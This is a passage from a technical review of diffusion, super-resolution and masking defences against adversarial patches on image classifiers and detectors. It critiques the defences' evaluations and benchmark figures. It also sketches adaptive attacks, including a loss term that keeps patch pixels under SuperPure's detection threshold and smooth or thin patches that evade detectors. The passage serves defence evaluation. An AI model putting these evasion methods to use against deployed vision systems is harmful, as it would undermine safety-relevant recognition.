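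The fall from 74.3% to 10.5% may not be due to the attacker's knowledge alone. The classifier and the photographs are also different, the adaptive attacks ran for 100 rounds instead of 500, and the patch size and DiffPure's settings may differ too. Even with no attack, DiffPure lowers Inception-V3's accuracy by 34.8 points, compared with 7.5 for ConvNeXt.

Comparing each attacked score with the purified clean score removes that part of the difference. On this measure, the patch lowers DiffPure's score by 54.7 points in the adaptive test and 2.1 in the non-adaptive one. For JPEG, the drops are 48.4 and 2.4. Adaptation is probably the main cause of such a wide gap, but it may not be the only one, since the non-adaptive RHDE stickers also lowered the purified Inception-V3's score by about 20 points in Kang and colleagues' tests. Attacking DiffPure on one classifier with the same kind of patch,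 once with knowledge of the purifier and once without, would settle the question, but neither group did this.

DiffPAD's lead over DIFFender is 1.7 points under AdvP, which chance could easily produce with two different sets of 512 photographs. Its 16.4-point lead under LaVAN is too large for that. Independent checks would help, but the public DiffPAD repository that Fu and colleagues link to held, at an early stage, only a notice that the code would come soon.

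### How far to trust BPDA

All the adaptive scores in the table depend on BPDA and its simplified gradients. For a purifier P and a classifier with error L, the exact gradient is

∇ₓ L(P(x)) = Jᵀ · ∇L, with ∇L taken at P(x)

The matrix J measures how much each output pixel of the purifier responds to each input pixel. BPDA usually replaces J with the identity matrix, as if the purifier copied each input pixel unchanged. As *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains, this ignores the purifier's influence on the gradient. Testers accept the shortcut because computing J through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of time and memory.

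Lee and Kim measured how much the shortcut matters for small perturbations. They attacked diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. When a purifier had too many steps to compute exact gradients, they used gradients from a copy with fewer steps. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
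| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |

Later work supports this. *ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and averages it over many random runs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also uses exact gradients and finds that DiffPure and GDMP both do worse than their creators claimed.

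*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) has the newest comparison. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, BPDA with averaging caused errors on 15.8% of images protected by DiffPure, while the strongest attack caused errors on 63.6%. For a defence that adds noise and then blurs the image, the figures were much closer, at 81.8% and 96.2%. The researchers computed all these attacks on a simpler diffusion purifier and then transferred them, so attacking DiffPure directly might give different results. The contrast still fits their explanation that the identity function approximates a blurring filter fairly well but diffusion poorly.

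None of these measurements involves patches. If the results also hold for patches, DiffPure's 10.5% is too high, which strengthens the conclusion that it fails against adaptive patches.

Under BPDA, DiffPure keeps 81% accuracy against small perturbations but only 10.5% against a patch. Differences in datasets and classifiers may explain part of this gap. The signal-to-noise calculation suggests another reason, which is that diffusion at a moderate noise level changes large, high-contrast shapes very little, so the identity may approximate its effect on them fairly well. BPDA could therefore be a better attack with patches than with faint noise, but none of these studies has tested this.

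The scores of diffusion-based patch defences could fall much further. Fu and colleagues suggest that DiffPAD succeeds partly because gradients are harder to approximate for a defence that changes a single region drastically than for one that changes the whole image slightly. This is equally a reason to doubt the test. Once the mask covers the patch, the patch's colours affect the classifier only by influencing the mask's size and position. BPDA treats every patch pixel as if it reached the classifier unchanged, so the attack keeps adjusting colours that the defence will delete, and the gradient contains no information about how to move the mask. Fu and colleagues also don't mention averaging over random runs, which Kang and colleagues used against DIFFender.

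### Attacks on the detector

An attacker who understood DiffPAD would try to mislead its detector, and could do so with a smooth patch, which loses little when the defence shrinks the image. Suppose, using invented error levels, that such a patch covers 8.2% of the picture and is restored with a typical error of 10 brightness levels, while the rest has an error of 5. The mean squared error is then about 31, below the cut-off of 62, so DiffPAD would treat the image as clean and leave the patch in place. However, a patch that smooth might not fool the classifier.

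An attacker could also change the patch's shape. Fu and colleagues assume that the patch is a square or fits inside one, and they name adversarial eyeglasses as a case that might break this assumption. It can fail badly for a long, thin patch. A square with the same area as a 10 × 200 pixel strip is about 45 pixels wide, so it could cover less than a quarter of the strip.

Some evidence suggests that trying to evade a detector of this kind weakens the attack. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a diffusion-based defence for object detectors, which find and label objects in a picture. Its adaptive test adds a term to the attacker's objective that rewards a patch for keeping its pattern after diffusion regenerates the image. With a weight of 0.5 on that term, the patches did much less harm to an undefended pedestrian detector, whose average precision was 0.761 under one attack and 0.765 under the other,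 out of a possible 1. They still failed to evade the defence. Surviving diffusion and fooling the model seem to have required different patterns, although the test tried only three non-zero weights of a single extra term.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested each defence against attacks designed for it. Those attacks easily bypassed SAC, even though SAC keeps 84.2% accuracy under adaptive AdvP in the Inception-V3 tests. The tasks differ, but a high score under a general-purpose attack does not guarantee much against one designed for the defence. The same study found DIFFender less susceptible than another generative defence, NutNet, and attributed this to the randomness of diffusion, which makes adaptive attacks harder to train. DiffPure once had the same advantage against small perturbations, but lost much of it when researchers computed better gradients.

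## SuperPure: super-resolution used to find the patch

Like DiffPAD (Fu et al.), SuperPure (Khalili et al.) shrinks an image, restores it and looks for places where the restored picture differs from the input. DiffPAD turns these errors into a single square and fills it by inpainting. SuperPure instead judges each pixel separately, blacks out those with the largest errors, and repeats the process on the result. In the basic version, the classifier receives the original photograph with some pixels blacked out, so super-resolution serves only to detect the patch. A variant called SuperPure+ adds a final super-resolution pass that rewrites the image.

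### How SuperPure builds its mask

The basic defence works as follows:

1. It shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction.
2. It enlarges the result to the original size with Real-ESRGAN, using the developers' published weights without further training.
3. It measures how far each restored pixel's colour is from the colour in the input.
4. It turns a pixel black if this distance is greater than a threshold λ, set to 0.7.
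5. It repeats these steps on the partly blackened image, and stops when a pass blanks fewer than four new pixels or the number of passes reaches a fixed limit.

The distance in step 3 combines the errors in red, green and blue:

d = √(Δr² + Δg² + Δb²)

Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so d is at most √3, or 1.73. If the three channels are wrong by the same amount, each error must exceed 0.40, or 103 brightness levels out of 255, to turn the pixel black. If only one channel is wrong, its error must exceed 178 levels. DiffPAD's threshold was about 35 levels in the earlier example.

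(The printed algorithm multiplies the image by a mask that is 1 where the error is large. This would keep the suspicious pixels and delete everything else, so the code presumably multiplies by 1 minus the mask.)

A high threshold protects ordinary photographs, which also lose fine detail when shrunk. Khalili and colleagues varied λ with a 64 × 64 pixel patch on their ResNet-152 classifier. Accuracy was poor at low values, levelled off from about 0.6 and was best around 0.75.

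For the same patch size, the first pass blanks 50.0% of the patch on average. The share rises to 68.9% after two passes, 77.0% after three and 83.2% after ten. The tenth pass blanks fewer than four more pixels, so the process typically ends there, with about 690 of the patch's 4,096 pixels left. Larger patches need more passes, and clean images need about three.

Khalili and colleagues say repetition is needed because the network can use local context, which each pass removes. Simple averaging has a similar effect. Take a light grey pixel with a value of 0.8 in every channel, inside a 4 × 4 block whose average is 0.5. If the network returns the average, the pixel's distance from it is 0.52 and the defence keeps the pixel. Once the defence has blackened three white pixels in the block, the average falls to 0.31 and the distance rises to 0.84, so the defence blackens the grey pixel too.

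This mechanism tends to keep dark patch pixels surrounded by black ones, because they differ little from the restored picture. Many of the remaining 690 pixels may be nearly black already. The mechanism may also remove a bright background pixel beside the patch, for the same reason it removes the light grey one. Khalili and colleagues count only the blanked pixels inside the patch, so the damage to the background is unknown.

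In its last step, SuperPure+ doubles the image's width and height with a second Real-ESRGAN model, then shrinks it back. Park and colleagues use the same operation before diffusion in PuriFlow. Khalili and colleagues enlarge first because shrinking first would discard details that the classifier needs. They compare the step to DiffPure, with enlargement corresponding to adding noise, but the comparison is loose because super-resolution adds nothing random.

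The complete defence takes 0.58 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and 0.53 without the final pass. Khalili and colleagues briefly tried SR3, a diffusion model for super-resolution, in place of Real-ESRGAN. They report only minor differences in robustness, but give no numbers for these, and say that SR3 took up to several seconds per image.

### A patch can change and still survive

SuperPure can find a patch only if super-resolution changes it. This seems to conflict with Khalili and colleagues' claim that super-resolution often leaves patches partly intact.

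They give two reasons for expecting large errors inside a patch. Neighbouring pixels in a patch are mostly unrelated, so the network cannot infer the lost ones from those that remain. The network has also learned from natural photographs, which a patch does not resemble. As expected, they measured a higher average error inside patches (0.6054) than elsewhere (0.0829). The ratio is 7.3, which they round up to about eight. They show one example image and do not say how many images the averages cover.

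They call these figures mean squared errors, which is hard to believe on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.6054 would mean that the restored patch was typically wrong by 198 brightness levels. Even restoring a fine chequerboard of black and white pixels as plain grey would give an error of only 128 levels. The figures are more likely to be averages of the colour distance d, which would make the typical error about 89 levels per channel inside the patch and 12 outside it. The patch average would then be slightly below the threshold of 0.7, which would fit a first pass that blanks half of the patch.

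An attack can survive super-resolution even when it produces errors this large. Imagine a shape made of alternating black and white pixels on a black background. Shrinking the image turns the shape solid grey, and suppose the network returns the same grey. Every pixel inside the shape has then changed by about 128 levels, a distance of 0.87, so SuperPure would blank the whole shape. Super-resolution alone would preserve the outline, and the attack would still work if the classifier responds to the coarse shape.

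If the attacker instead used a solid grey shape, super-resolution would reproduce it almost unchanged except at its edges, and SuperPure would leave it in the image. From a distance, this shape looks like the finely textured one and may affect the classifier similarly, but the mask removes only the textured one. SuperPure therefore depends on patches having fine texture, which the attacker controls.

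Khalili and colleagues also tested the reverse order, enlarging the image before shrinking it during the masking stage, so that the network worked on the intact patch. Accuracy on ResNet-152 hardly changed. With a 64 × 64 patch it was 65.90%, compared with 66.20% in the usual order, and the difference was at most 1.54 points at any patch size. If the network had enlarged the patch faithfully, shrinking would have returned something close to the original and left little to detect. The network must therefore alter these patches a good deal even without shrinking the image first. The accuracy figures do not show whether it smooths their texture or exaggerates it.

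### Accuracy by patch size

The main tests use 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. The attack is non-adaptive and runs for 100 rounds. Each round can change a pixel value by 0.05, so a pixel can cross the whole brightness range several times during the attack. The table gives ResNet-152's accuracy in per cent.

| Patch size | Share of image | No defence | SuperPure | SuperPure+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
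| No patch | 0% | 71.70 | 71.20 | 79.86 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 45.10 | 70.48 | 76.74 |
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 24.52 | 70.10 | 76.30 |
| 48 × 48 | 4.6% | 14.28 | 68.52 | 74.20 |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 4.38 | 66.20 | 70.64 |
| 96 × 96 | 18.4% | 0.10 | 58.18 | 57.84 |

With a 64 × 64 patch, SuperPure's accuracy stays within 5.0 points of its accuracy on clean images. With a 96 × 96 patch, the gap is 13.0 points. As with DIFFender, scores with a perfect mask would show how much of that loss comes from masking errors, but Khalili and colleagues don't report any.

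Khalili and colleagues never tested Real-ESRGAN alone on these patches. They ran the final pass without masking, but only on clean photographs. Running it on the 64 × 64 patches would have tested their claim about super-resolution directly. Their reasons for adding a mask are also narrower than the claim. In their method section, they say plain shrinking and enlarging fails against adaptive attacks and scattered patches, which is different from saying that learned super-resolution fails against any large patch.

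Two other results come close to the missing test, but they conflict. Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, found that adversarial examples made against classifiers can survive a super-resolution network. They were studying privacy, and their finding is about adversarial examples in general, so it may not apply to opaque patches. By contrast, SuperPure scores 0% against DorPatch, an attack with faint, scattered patches, while SuperPure+ scores 59%. The mask had failed there, so the recovery must come from the super-resolution pass. But faint patches are close to the small perturbations that super-resolution already handles well, so this result does not carry over to a single strong patch.

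Khalili and colleagues also tested SuperPure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Against a 32 × 32 patch, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 2.38% to 85.78% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.06% to 62.26% on CIFAR-100. Without an attack or a defence, the classifier scored 94.60% and 80.09%.

The CIFAR images should be easy for the detector. Khalili and colleagues enlarged each photograph from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels to make room for the patch. The enlarged photograph is very smooth, so shrinking it by a factor of four removes little, while a patch made at full size can still contain fine grain. Yet accuracy remained 8.8 and 17.8 points below the undefended clean scores, even with a patch covering only 1.6% of the picture. Since there are no scores for clean CIFAR images after purification, the loss could be due to the defence, the patch or both.

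In a small object-detection test, a 96 × 96 patch reduced the Faster R-CNN detector's precision from 60% to 35%, and SuperPure restored it to 58%. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, so it does not reflect objects the detector missed.

### Does the final pass sharpen what is left?

Comparing SuperPure with SuperPure+ gives the closest evidence on sharpening. The two are identical until the last step, where SuperPure+ applies super-resolution to an image that may still contain part of the patch. The table shows how many percentage points this step adds to accuracy.

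| Patch size | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | +8.02 | +8.66 | +7.98 |
| 16 × 16 | +6.40 | +6.26 | +3.78 |
| 32 × 32 | +4.16 | +6.20 | +2.14 |
| 48 × 48 | +4.66 | +5.68 | −1.86 |
| 64 × 64 | +4.30 | +4.44 | −5.70 |
| 96 × 96 | +3.14 | −0.34 | −13.64 |

The final pass raises the accuracy of all three classifiers on clean images by about eight points. ViT-B/16, a transformer, also gains at every patch size, while ResNet-152 neither gains nor loses at the largest. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, starts to lose accuracy at 48 × 48. With the largest patch, the final pass reduces its accuracy from 41.86% to 28.22%, a drop far too large to be chance with 5,000 images. Khalili and colleagues describe the final pass as beneficial for robustness against single patches and do not discuss these losses.

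The gain should shrink somewhat as the patch grows, because super-resolution can only improve the visible part of the object and a larger patch hides more of it. But this would only bring the gain towards zero, whereas EfficientNet's accuracy falls well below what it was before the pass. Super-resolution must therefore make something in the attacked images more harmful.

Sharpened remnants of the patch would explain it. The network might join isolated bright pixels into lines or blobs, or give a faint shape a clean edge. Khalili and colleagues generate a separate patch for each classifier, so the remnants in the EfficientNet test differ from those in the ViT test. EfficientNet also seems more sensitive to what the mask leaves behind. With a 64 × 64 patch and no final pass, it falls 8.7 points below its clean score, compared with 5.0 for ResNet and 4.6 for ViT.

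The black pixels are another possible cause. Real-ESRGAN learned to repair blurred and compressed photographs, which look very different from a speckled black region. The network could turn such a region into a conspicuous texture that confuses EfficientNet, even if none of the attacker's pattern remained. The arithmetic of the masking suggests that most of the surviving patch pixels are nearly black. If so, this explanation becomes more likely, and sharpened remnants of the pattern become a less likely cause.

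One extra run would help to decide whether the black region or the remnants of the patch reduce EfficientNet's accuracy. The tester would blank the entire patch by hand, using its known position, and then apply the final pass. If EfficientNet still lost accuracy, the black region would be the cause. If it gained accuracy, the remnants would be the cause, and replacing Real-ESRGAN with ordinary interpolation would then show whether the detail added by the network matters. Without such a run, sharpening is a possible but unproven explanation for the EfficientNet result, and the ViT result shows that any such effect is not general.

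### The missing accuracy on clean images

SuperPure raises accuracy on clean photographs by eight points, which is odd for a purifier. In Park and colleagues' tests, the same operation lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The increase is probably due to SuperPure's unusually low undefended scores.

Khalili and colleagues used classifiers from the software library PyTorch, which publishes each one's accuracy on ImageNet. The table compares the scores in their paper with those in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*. Where PyTorch offers several sets of weights for one classifier, the table gives the lowest and highest published figures. All numbers are percentage accuracies on clean images.

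| Classifier | SuperPure paper, undefended | Final pass only | Published by PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 60.76 | 70.60 | 77.69 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 61.00 | 74.46 | 78.47–81.60 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 47.12 | 58.28 | 73.36 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.84 | 84.82 | 81.07–85.30 |
| ResNet-152 | 71.70 | 81.52 | 78.31–82.28 |

The undefended scores are 6 to 26 points below the lowest published figures. The choice of 5,000 photographs cannot explain this gap, because chance would typically move a score by little more than one point. Other groups reproduce the published accuracies. For example, Park and colleagues report 76.1% for ResNet-50, which matches one of PyTorch's two figures for that network.

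PyTorch warns that each classifier needs its own resizing and scaling of the input, and that getting this wrong can lower accuracy. Such a mistake would account for the low scores and could also explain why the final pass helps so much. If the photographs reached the classifier blurred, a network trained to remove blur would repair them. Alternatively, images that go through the final pass may be resized more suitably, in which case little of the improvement comes from the super-resolution network.

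Either way, the eight-point gain is weak evidence that super-resolution improves accuracy beyond what a properly prepared classifier achieves. Khalili and colleagues emphasise that SuperPure+ on attacked images beats the undefended ResNet-152 on clean ones, at patch sizes up to 48 × 48, but its highest score under attack, 76.74%, is below both published figures for that network without any defence.

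The poor preparation of the images has less effect on the comparison between SuperPure and no defence, because both use the same classifiers on the same photographs. A rise from 4.38% to 66.20% is much too large to come from this fault. The problem is more serious for the evidence on sharpening. If a crisp patch were pasted onto a blurred photograph, the final pass would improve the background a lot and change the patch differently. That balance could shift with properly prepared images.

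Several of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For ViT without a patch, SuperPure scores 74.96% in the main results but 80% in a later comparison that supposedly uses the same classifier. With a 32 × 32 patch, the scores are 73.66% and 75%. These discrepancies do not change which defence performs best, but they make differences of a few points unreliable. *SuperPure* is a preprint, and no revised version or independent test of the defence seems to have appeared.

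### The white-box test

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows every part of the classifier and the defence. Khalili and colleagues tested this on ResNet-152 at two patch sizes and say that further tests would have required too much computation. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the non-adaptive results for comparison.

| Defence and attack | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, non-adaptive | 14.28 | 4.38 |
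| Plain shrinking and enlarging, white-box | 9.12 | 4.89 |
| SuperPure, non-adaptive | 68.52 | 66.20 |
| SuperPure+, non-adaptive | 74.20 | 70.64 |
| SuperPure or SuperPure+, white-box | 60.38 | 51.52 |

It is unclear whether the last row describes SuperPure or SuperPure+, because Khalili and colleagues label it with both names but refer to SuperPure+ in their text. The white-box attack lowers the 64 × 64 result by 14.7 points if the row describes SuperPure and by 19.1 if it describes SuperPure+. Khalili and colleagues call the drop relatively small and expect similar results on other classifiers. The EfficientNet result is a reason to doubt this, since SuperPure+ already falls to 46.72% on that classifier with a non-adaptive patch of the same size.

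SuperPure adds a trained network, a mask and repeated passes, and the test changes all three at once. The gap between 4.89% for plain resizing and 51.52% for SuperPure therefore does not measure the value of masking alone. This comparison also lacks learned super-resolution without a mask.

Khalili and colleagues ran the masking process twice, with the same threshold, on a patch that an attacker had smoothed to survive resizing. The defence failed to mask the patch when it used plain interpolation but succeeded when it used Real-ESRGAN, which shows the network's contribution. The network evidently changed the smooth patch a lot, perhaps by adding texture, so the solid grey shape described earlier may be harder to hide than simple averaging implies. The evidence is a single pair of pictures, though, and the attacker had apparently smoothed the patch to withstand interpolation, not Real-ESRGAN.

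The main reason to doubt SuperPure's white-box scores is that Khalili and colleagues attribute its robustness partly to operations that "do not preserve gradients in a predictable way". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treat reliance on such operations as a warning sign that a defence may be weaker than it looks.

The obvious obstacle to a gradient-based attack on SuperPure is its threshold, which, like DIFFender's, has no usable gradient. An attacker who follows the exact gradient learns how the surviving pixels influence the classifier, but not how to keep a pixel from being blanked. Khalili and colleagues say the attacker can compute gradients through every component, but they don't explain how the attack handles the threshold.

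A better-suited attack would reward the patch for staying below the threshold. For example, the attacker could maximise

L(F(x_adv)) − c · Σ max(0, d − 0.7)

where L is the classifier's error, F is the classifier, and the sum runs over the pixels of the patch. The constant c sets the importance of avoiding detection. The second term is zero when no patch pixel would be blanked, and it has a usable gradient whenever one would. If the attacker succeeded against the basic version of SuperPure, the patch would reach the classifier untouched.

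The high threshold could allow this. Suppose every patch pixel has a brightness between 26 and 229, each 4 × 4 block averages mid-grey, and the network returns this average. The largest possible distance is then 0.69, which is below the threshold, so SuperPure would blank nothing even though the patch uses four fifths of the brightness range. Real-ESRGAN does more than return averages, so an actual attack would have to include the network when computing the patch, which the white-box setting allows.

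Such an attack might still fail, as a comparable one did in the *DisPatch* experiments. Until someone tries it on SuperPure, 51.52% is best read as the accuracy under one attack whose details are mostly unknown.

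## Masks made without a purifier: trained detectors and PatchCleanser

SuperPure uses super-resolution mainly to decide which pixels to blank out, but other defences choose them without a purifier. Some detect patches with a trained network or by looking for statistical signs of them. PatchCleanser covers each part of the image in turn and compares the classifier's predictions. If such masks work well, a defender may not need a purifier, whether or not purifiers leave patches intact.

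### Why blanking differs from cleaning

A purifier's output depends on the patch, so an attacker can search for colours and shapes that still fool the classifier after purification. Blanking can break that link. Let M be 0 at the pixels that the defence blanks out and 1 everywhere else. If the mask covers the whole patch,

M·x_adv = M·[(1 − A)·x + A·δ] = M·x

The content of the patch, δ, no longer appears in the formula. The classifier receives the same picture as if the defence had blanked those pixels in the clean photograph, so it loses only what the mask hides. But a detector computes M from the attacked image, so an attacker can still design the patch to shift the mask or escape detection.

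In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues blanked each patch at its known position to measure how much accuracy is lost by hiding pixels. This test was missing for DIFFender and SuperPure. The table shows accuracy in per cent under masked projected gradient descent, the type of attack also used on SuperPure.

| Test | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, perfect mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, patch covering 2% | 81.6 | 14.4 | 81.4 |
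| Remote-sensing images, patch covering 9% | 92.9 | 3.0 | 87.8 |

A perfect mask lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points with the small patch and 5.1 with the large one. The two rows use different images and classifiers, so patch size may not be the only reason for the difference.

In practice, the defence has to find the patch first. In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) put a patch covering 5% of the image at a random position in each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 14.0%, and blanking the region their method located raised it to 85.8%.

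ScaleCert looks for the patch in the network's first layers, which respond to simple local patterns. In about 75% of patched images, the 200 strongest responses formed a single cluster, whereas in most clean images they formed more than three. The defence keeps only the strongest responses and slides a blank window over the parts of the image that produce them. If a group of neighbouring windows all change the prediction to the same new label, the patch is probably there.

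The remaining 14.2% of errors could come from patches that ScaleCert failed to locate or from objects that the blanked region hid. A perfect mask led to far fewer errors in Xu and colleagues' tests, so mistakes in locating the patch probably account for a large part of the 14.2%.

On the remote-sensing images, Xu and colleagues also tested two defences that do not use a mask. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was only 4.1%, compared with about 75% in Fu and colleagues' test of non-adaptive patches on ImageNet. The remote-sensing patch was probably larger, and the attack may also have taken the compression into account. Training the classifier on attacked images gave 71.8% accuracy under attack and 83.9% on clean images. A classifier can therefore withstand a large patch without a mask, although a perfect mask did 16 points better under attack and did not change clean accuracy.

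The defences ranked differently in object detection. Without a defence, the attack reduced average precision from 49.2% to 6.5%. Training on attacked images raised precision to 16.8%, JPEG compression to 30.0% and a perfect mask to 43.0%.

### Four ways to find a patch

SAC, PatchZero, Jedi and PAD all locate a patch before removing it, but they rely on different signs.

- SAC, short for Segment and Complete, uses a trained network to label each pixel as patch or background. The completing step, as the name suggests, extends a partial detection to a whole patch shape.
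- PatchZero also labels pixels with a trained network. It widens the mask by a few pixels, because the network sometimes misses the border of the patch, and fills the region with the average colour of the dataset.
- Jedi looks for areas of high entropy. A second network then extends these areas to cover the whole patch.
- PAD needs no training on patches. It looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings and that change differently when the image is compressed again. A general-purpose segmentation model, Segment Anything, supplies the outlines.

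Entropy is a sum over the brightness values v in a small window:

H = −Σ p_v · log₂(p_v)

Here p_v is the share of pixels with brightness v. A window of uniform brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window with all 256 brightness values in equal numbers has 8 bits. Jedi relies on a patch having higher entropy than the scene around it. It might miss a smooth patch or mistake leaves or gravel for a patch.

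PAD measures the relation between regions by their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The mutual information between two image regions is zero if the pixel values in one don't help predict those in the other. PAD assumes that a patch shares little information with the scene, but an ordinary object can also share little with it. SAC and PatchZero may miss a patch that looks unlike their training examples.

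A detector that misses patches has high clean accuracy but low robust accuracy. Frequent false alarms lower both. In Khalili and colleagues' ImageNet tests, PAD reduces the ViT classifier's clean accuracy from 74.8% to 44.8%. Accuracy with a 64 × 64 pixel patch is about the same, at 45.6%, so nearly all the errors seem to come from PAD blanking parts of the object.

Xu and colleagues' PatchZero is much less accurate when the attacker knows about its detector. On ImageNet, a patch made against the classifier alone left 75.6% accuracy, 5.8 points below the accuracy with a perfect mask. An adaptive patch reduced it to 55.5%, even though the detector's training had included such attacks.

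That adaptive attack has to get past a threshold, as attacks on DIFFender and SuperPure do. Xu and colleagues computed gradients as if the threshold were a smooth S-shaped curve. They believe this makes the attack stronger than computing them as if the threshold returned its input unchanged, the approximation used to test SAC. Kang and colleagues used a straight-through estimator for DIFFender, which usually means this simpler approximation. This is another reason to treat DIFFender's adaptive scores with caution.

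### An independent comparison on object detectors

Most of these scores come from the developers of one of the defences compared. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports a broader test by a separate group, on object detectors that find people in pictures. The researchers used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches against 11 detectors, and applied each patch to 1,000 images. Most of the patches are meant to hide people, and the researchers put a copy on every person in each image.

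The main measure is average precision, which is high if the network finds most of the people and reports few that are not there. A reported position counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The table gives average precision in per cent over the 11 networks, against patches that hide people and were made without taking the defence into account. The last column gives the lowest score on any network against any of these attacks.

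| Defence | No patch | Average with patches | Lowest with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NAPGuard is a trained detector that draws boxes around patches. NutNet uses a network trained to reproduce only clean images, and masks the areas that the network reproduces badly. PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet have almost the same average, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image.

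Without a defense, average precision on clean images is 92.7%, so SAC causes almost no false alarms, but it misses many patches. DIFFender does worse than SAC here, although it did better in Kang and colleagues' classification tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* explains in its supplement that DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so the researchers had to rebuild parts of it. Their version may be weaker than the original.

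The benchmark gives an average of 30.7% without a defence, but this is very unlikely to be an average over the same patches, because the undefended networks score between 34% and 73% under five attacks that it reports separately. It is therefore safer to compare defences with each other than with the 30.7%.

Mask accuracy alone does not determine how well a defence works. Against the T-SEA attack, the masks from SAC and PAD are similarly inaccurate, with an intersection over union of 21% for SAC and 24% for PAD. Yet average precision is 48.8% with SAC and 73.6% with PAD.

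The researchers found that SAC tends to draw masks that are too small, while PAD often includes large parts of the background. If a patch covers 100 pixels, a 25-pixel mask inside it and a 400-pixel mask that covers it completely both score 25%. The small mask leaves three quarters of the patch in place, while the large one removes the whole patch but also hides 300 other pixels.

How much those other pixels matter depends on the task. PAD lowers scores on clean images by only 1.3 points in the benchmark, but by 30 points on ViT in Khalili and colleagues' classification test. In the benchmark's test with printed patches, which used 540 frames taken with a phone, PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it often mistook people for patches.

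How the masked region is filled makes little difference. The researchers found black slightly better than grey, while inpainting helped some defences but not others. This agrees with the small benefit of inpainting in DiffPAD.

Larger patches were easier to detect, but average precision was still lower with them, probably because they hide more of the person.

### Natural-looking patches

Most of the defences gained little against patches that look like ordinary pictures. GNAP and DM-NAP use generative models to make patches that resemble photographs of dogs. The table gives average precision (%) under these two attacks and two conventional ones, T-SEA and AdvPatch.

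| Defence | T-SEA | AdvPatch | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 33.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| SAC | 48.8 | 52.4 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| PAD | 73.6 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| NAPGuard | 79.2 | 74.4 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| NutNet | 68.0 | 72.3 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| DIFFender | 47.6 | 51.6 | 67.5 | 72.1 |

With these attacks, a natural appearance makes a patch harder to find but also less harmful. SAC has almost no effect on the dog patches, and DIFFender makes the result under GNAP six points worse than no defence. But undefended networks still score more than 70% against the dog patches, so a defence has only about 20 points to recover, and PAD recovers roughly half of that or more.

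The benchmark team concluded that detectors miss the dog patches because they differ from the patches seen in training. A statistical measure of the distance between groups of images, based on a neural network's features, placed the conventional patches close together and the dog patches further away. Earlier researchers thought that natural-looking patches escape detection because their fine detail resembles that of the surroundings, but the team found little difference between the dog patches and the conventional ones in how much coarse and fine detail they contain.

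Retraining on the benchmark's patches supports this. It raised SAC's average precision under GNAP from 70.0% to 76.9%. The training set included GNAP patches, so the better evidence is SAC's improvement from 4.2% to 71.3% under AdvCloak, an attack left out of the training. But Adyolo, another trained detector, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% against the same attack, so a more varied training set does not solve the problem for every detector.

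### Detectors under adaptive attack

The benchmark's adaptive attack on PAD required the patch to blend in with its surroundings, because the researchers could not compute gradients through the Segment Anything model. PAD's results hardly changed. PAD may be robust to such attacks, but the lack of gradients also limits the attack, much as it limits tests of diffusion purifiers.

Jedi also held up fairly well. The researchers explain that an attacker gains little by lowering a patch's entropy to hide it from Jedi, because the patch then becomes less effective against the network. Han and colleagues found a similar conflict in ScaleCert, where the strong first-layer responses that reveal a patch also seem to help the attack succeed. When they penalised a patch for causing these responses, ScaleCert's accuracy in judging whether and where a patch was present fell to 82.1%, but the attack's success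 rate fell to 7.9%.

PatchZero's loss of 20 points shows that this does not protect every detector, and failed attacks cannot rule out a better one.

### How PatchCleanser works

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids the problem by using masks that do not depend on the image. The defender chooses a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers any patch up to that size, wherever the attacker puts it. The attacker cannot move the masks, but can still influence the classifier's predictions.

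The defence then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask separately and records the classifier's prediction. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label and looks at every mask that gave a different one.
3. It keeps one of these dissenting masks in place and adds every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If all the predictions with two masks match the dissenting label, the defence returns that label.
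4. If they do not all match, it moves on to the next dissenting mask. If none of them passes, it returns the most common label from the first round.

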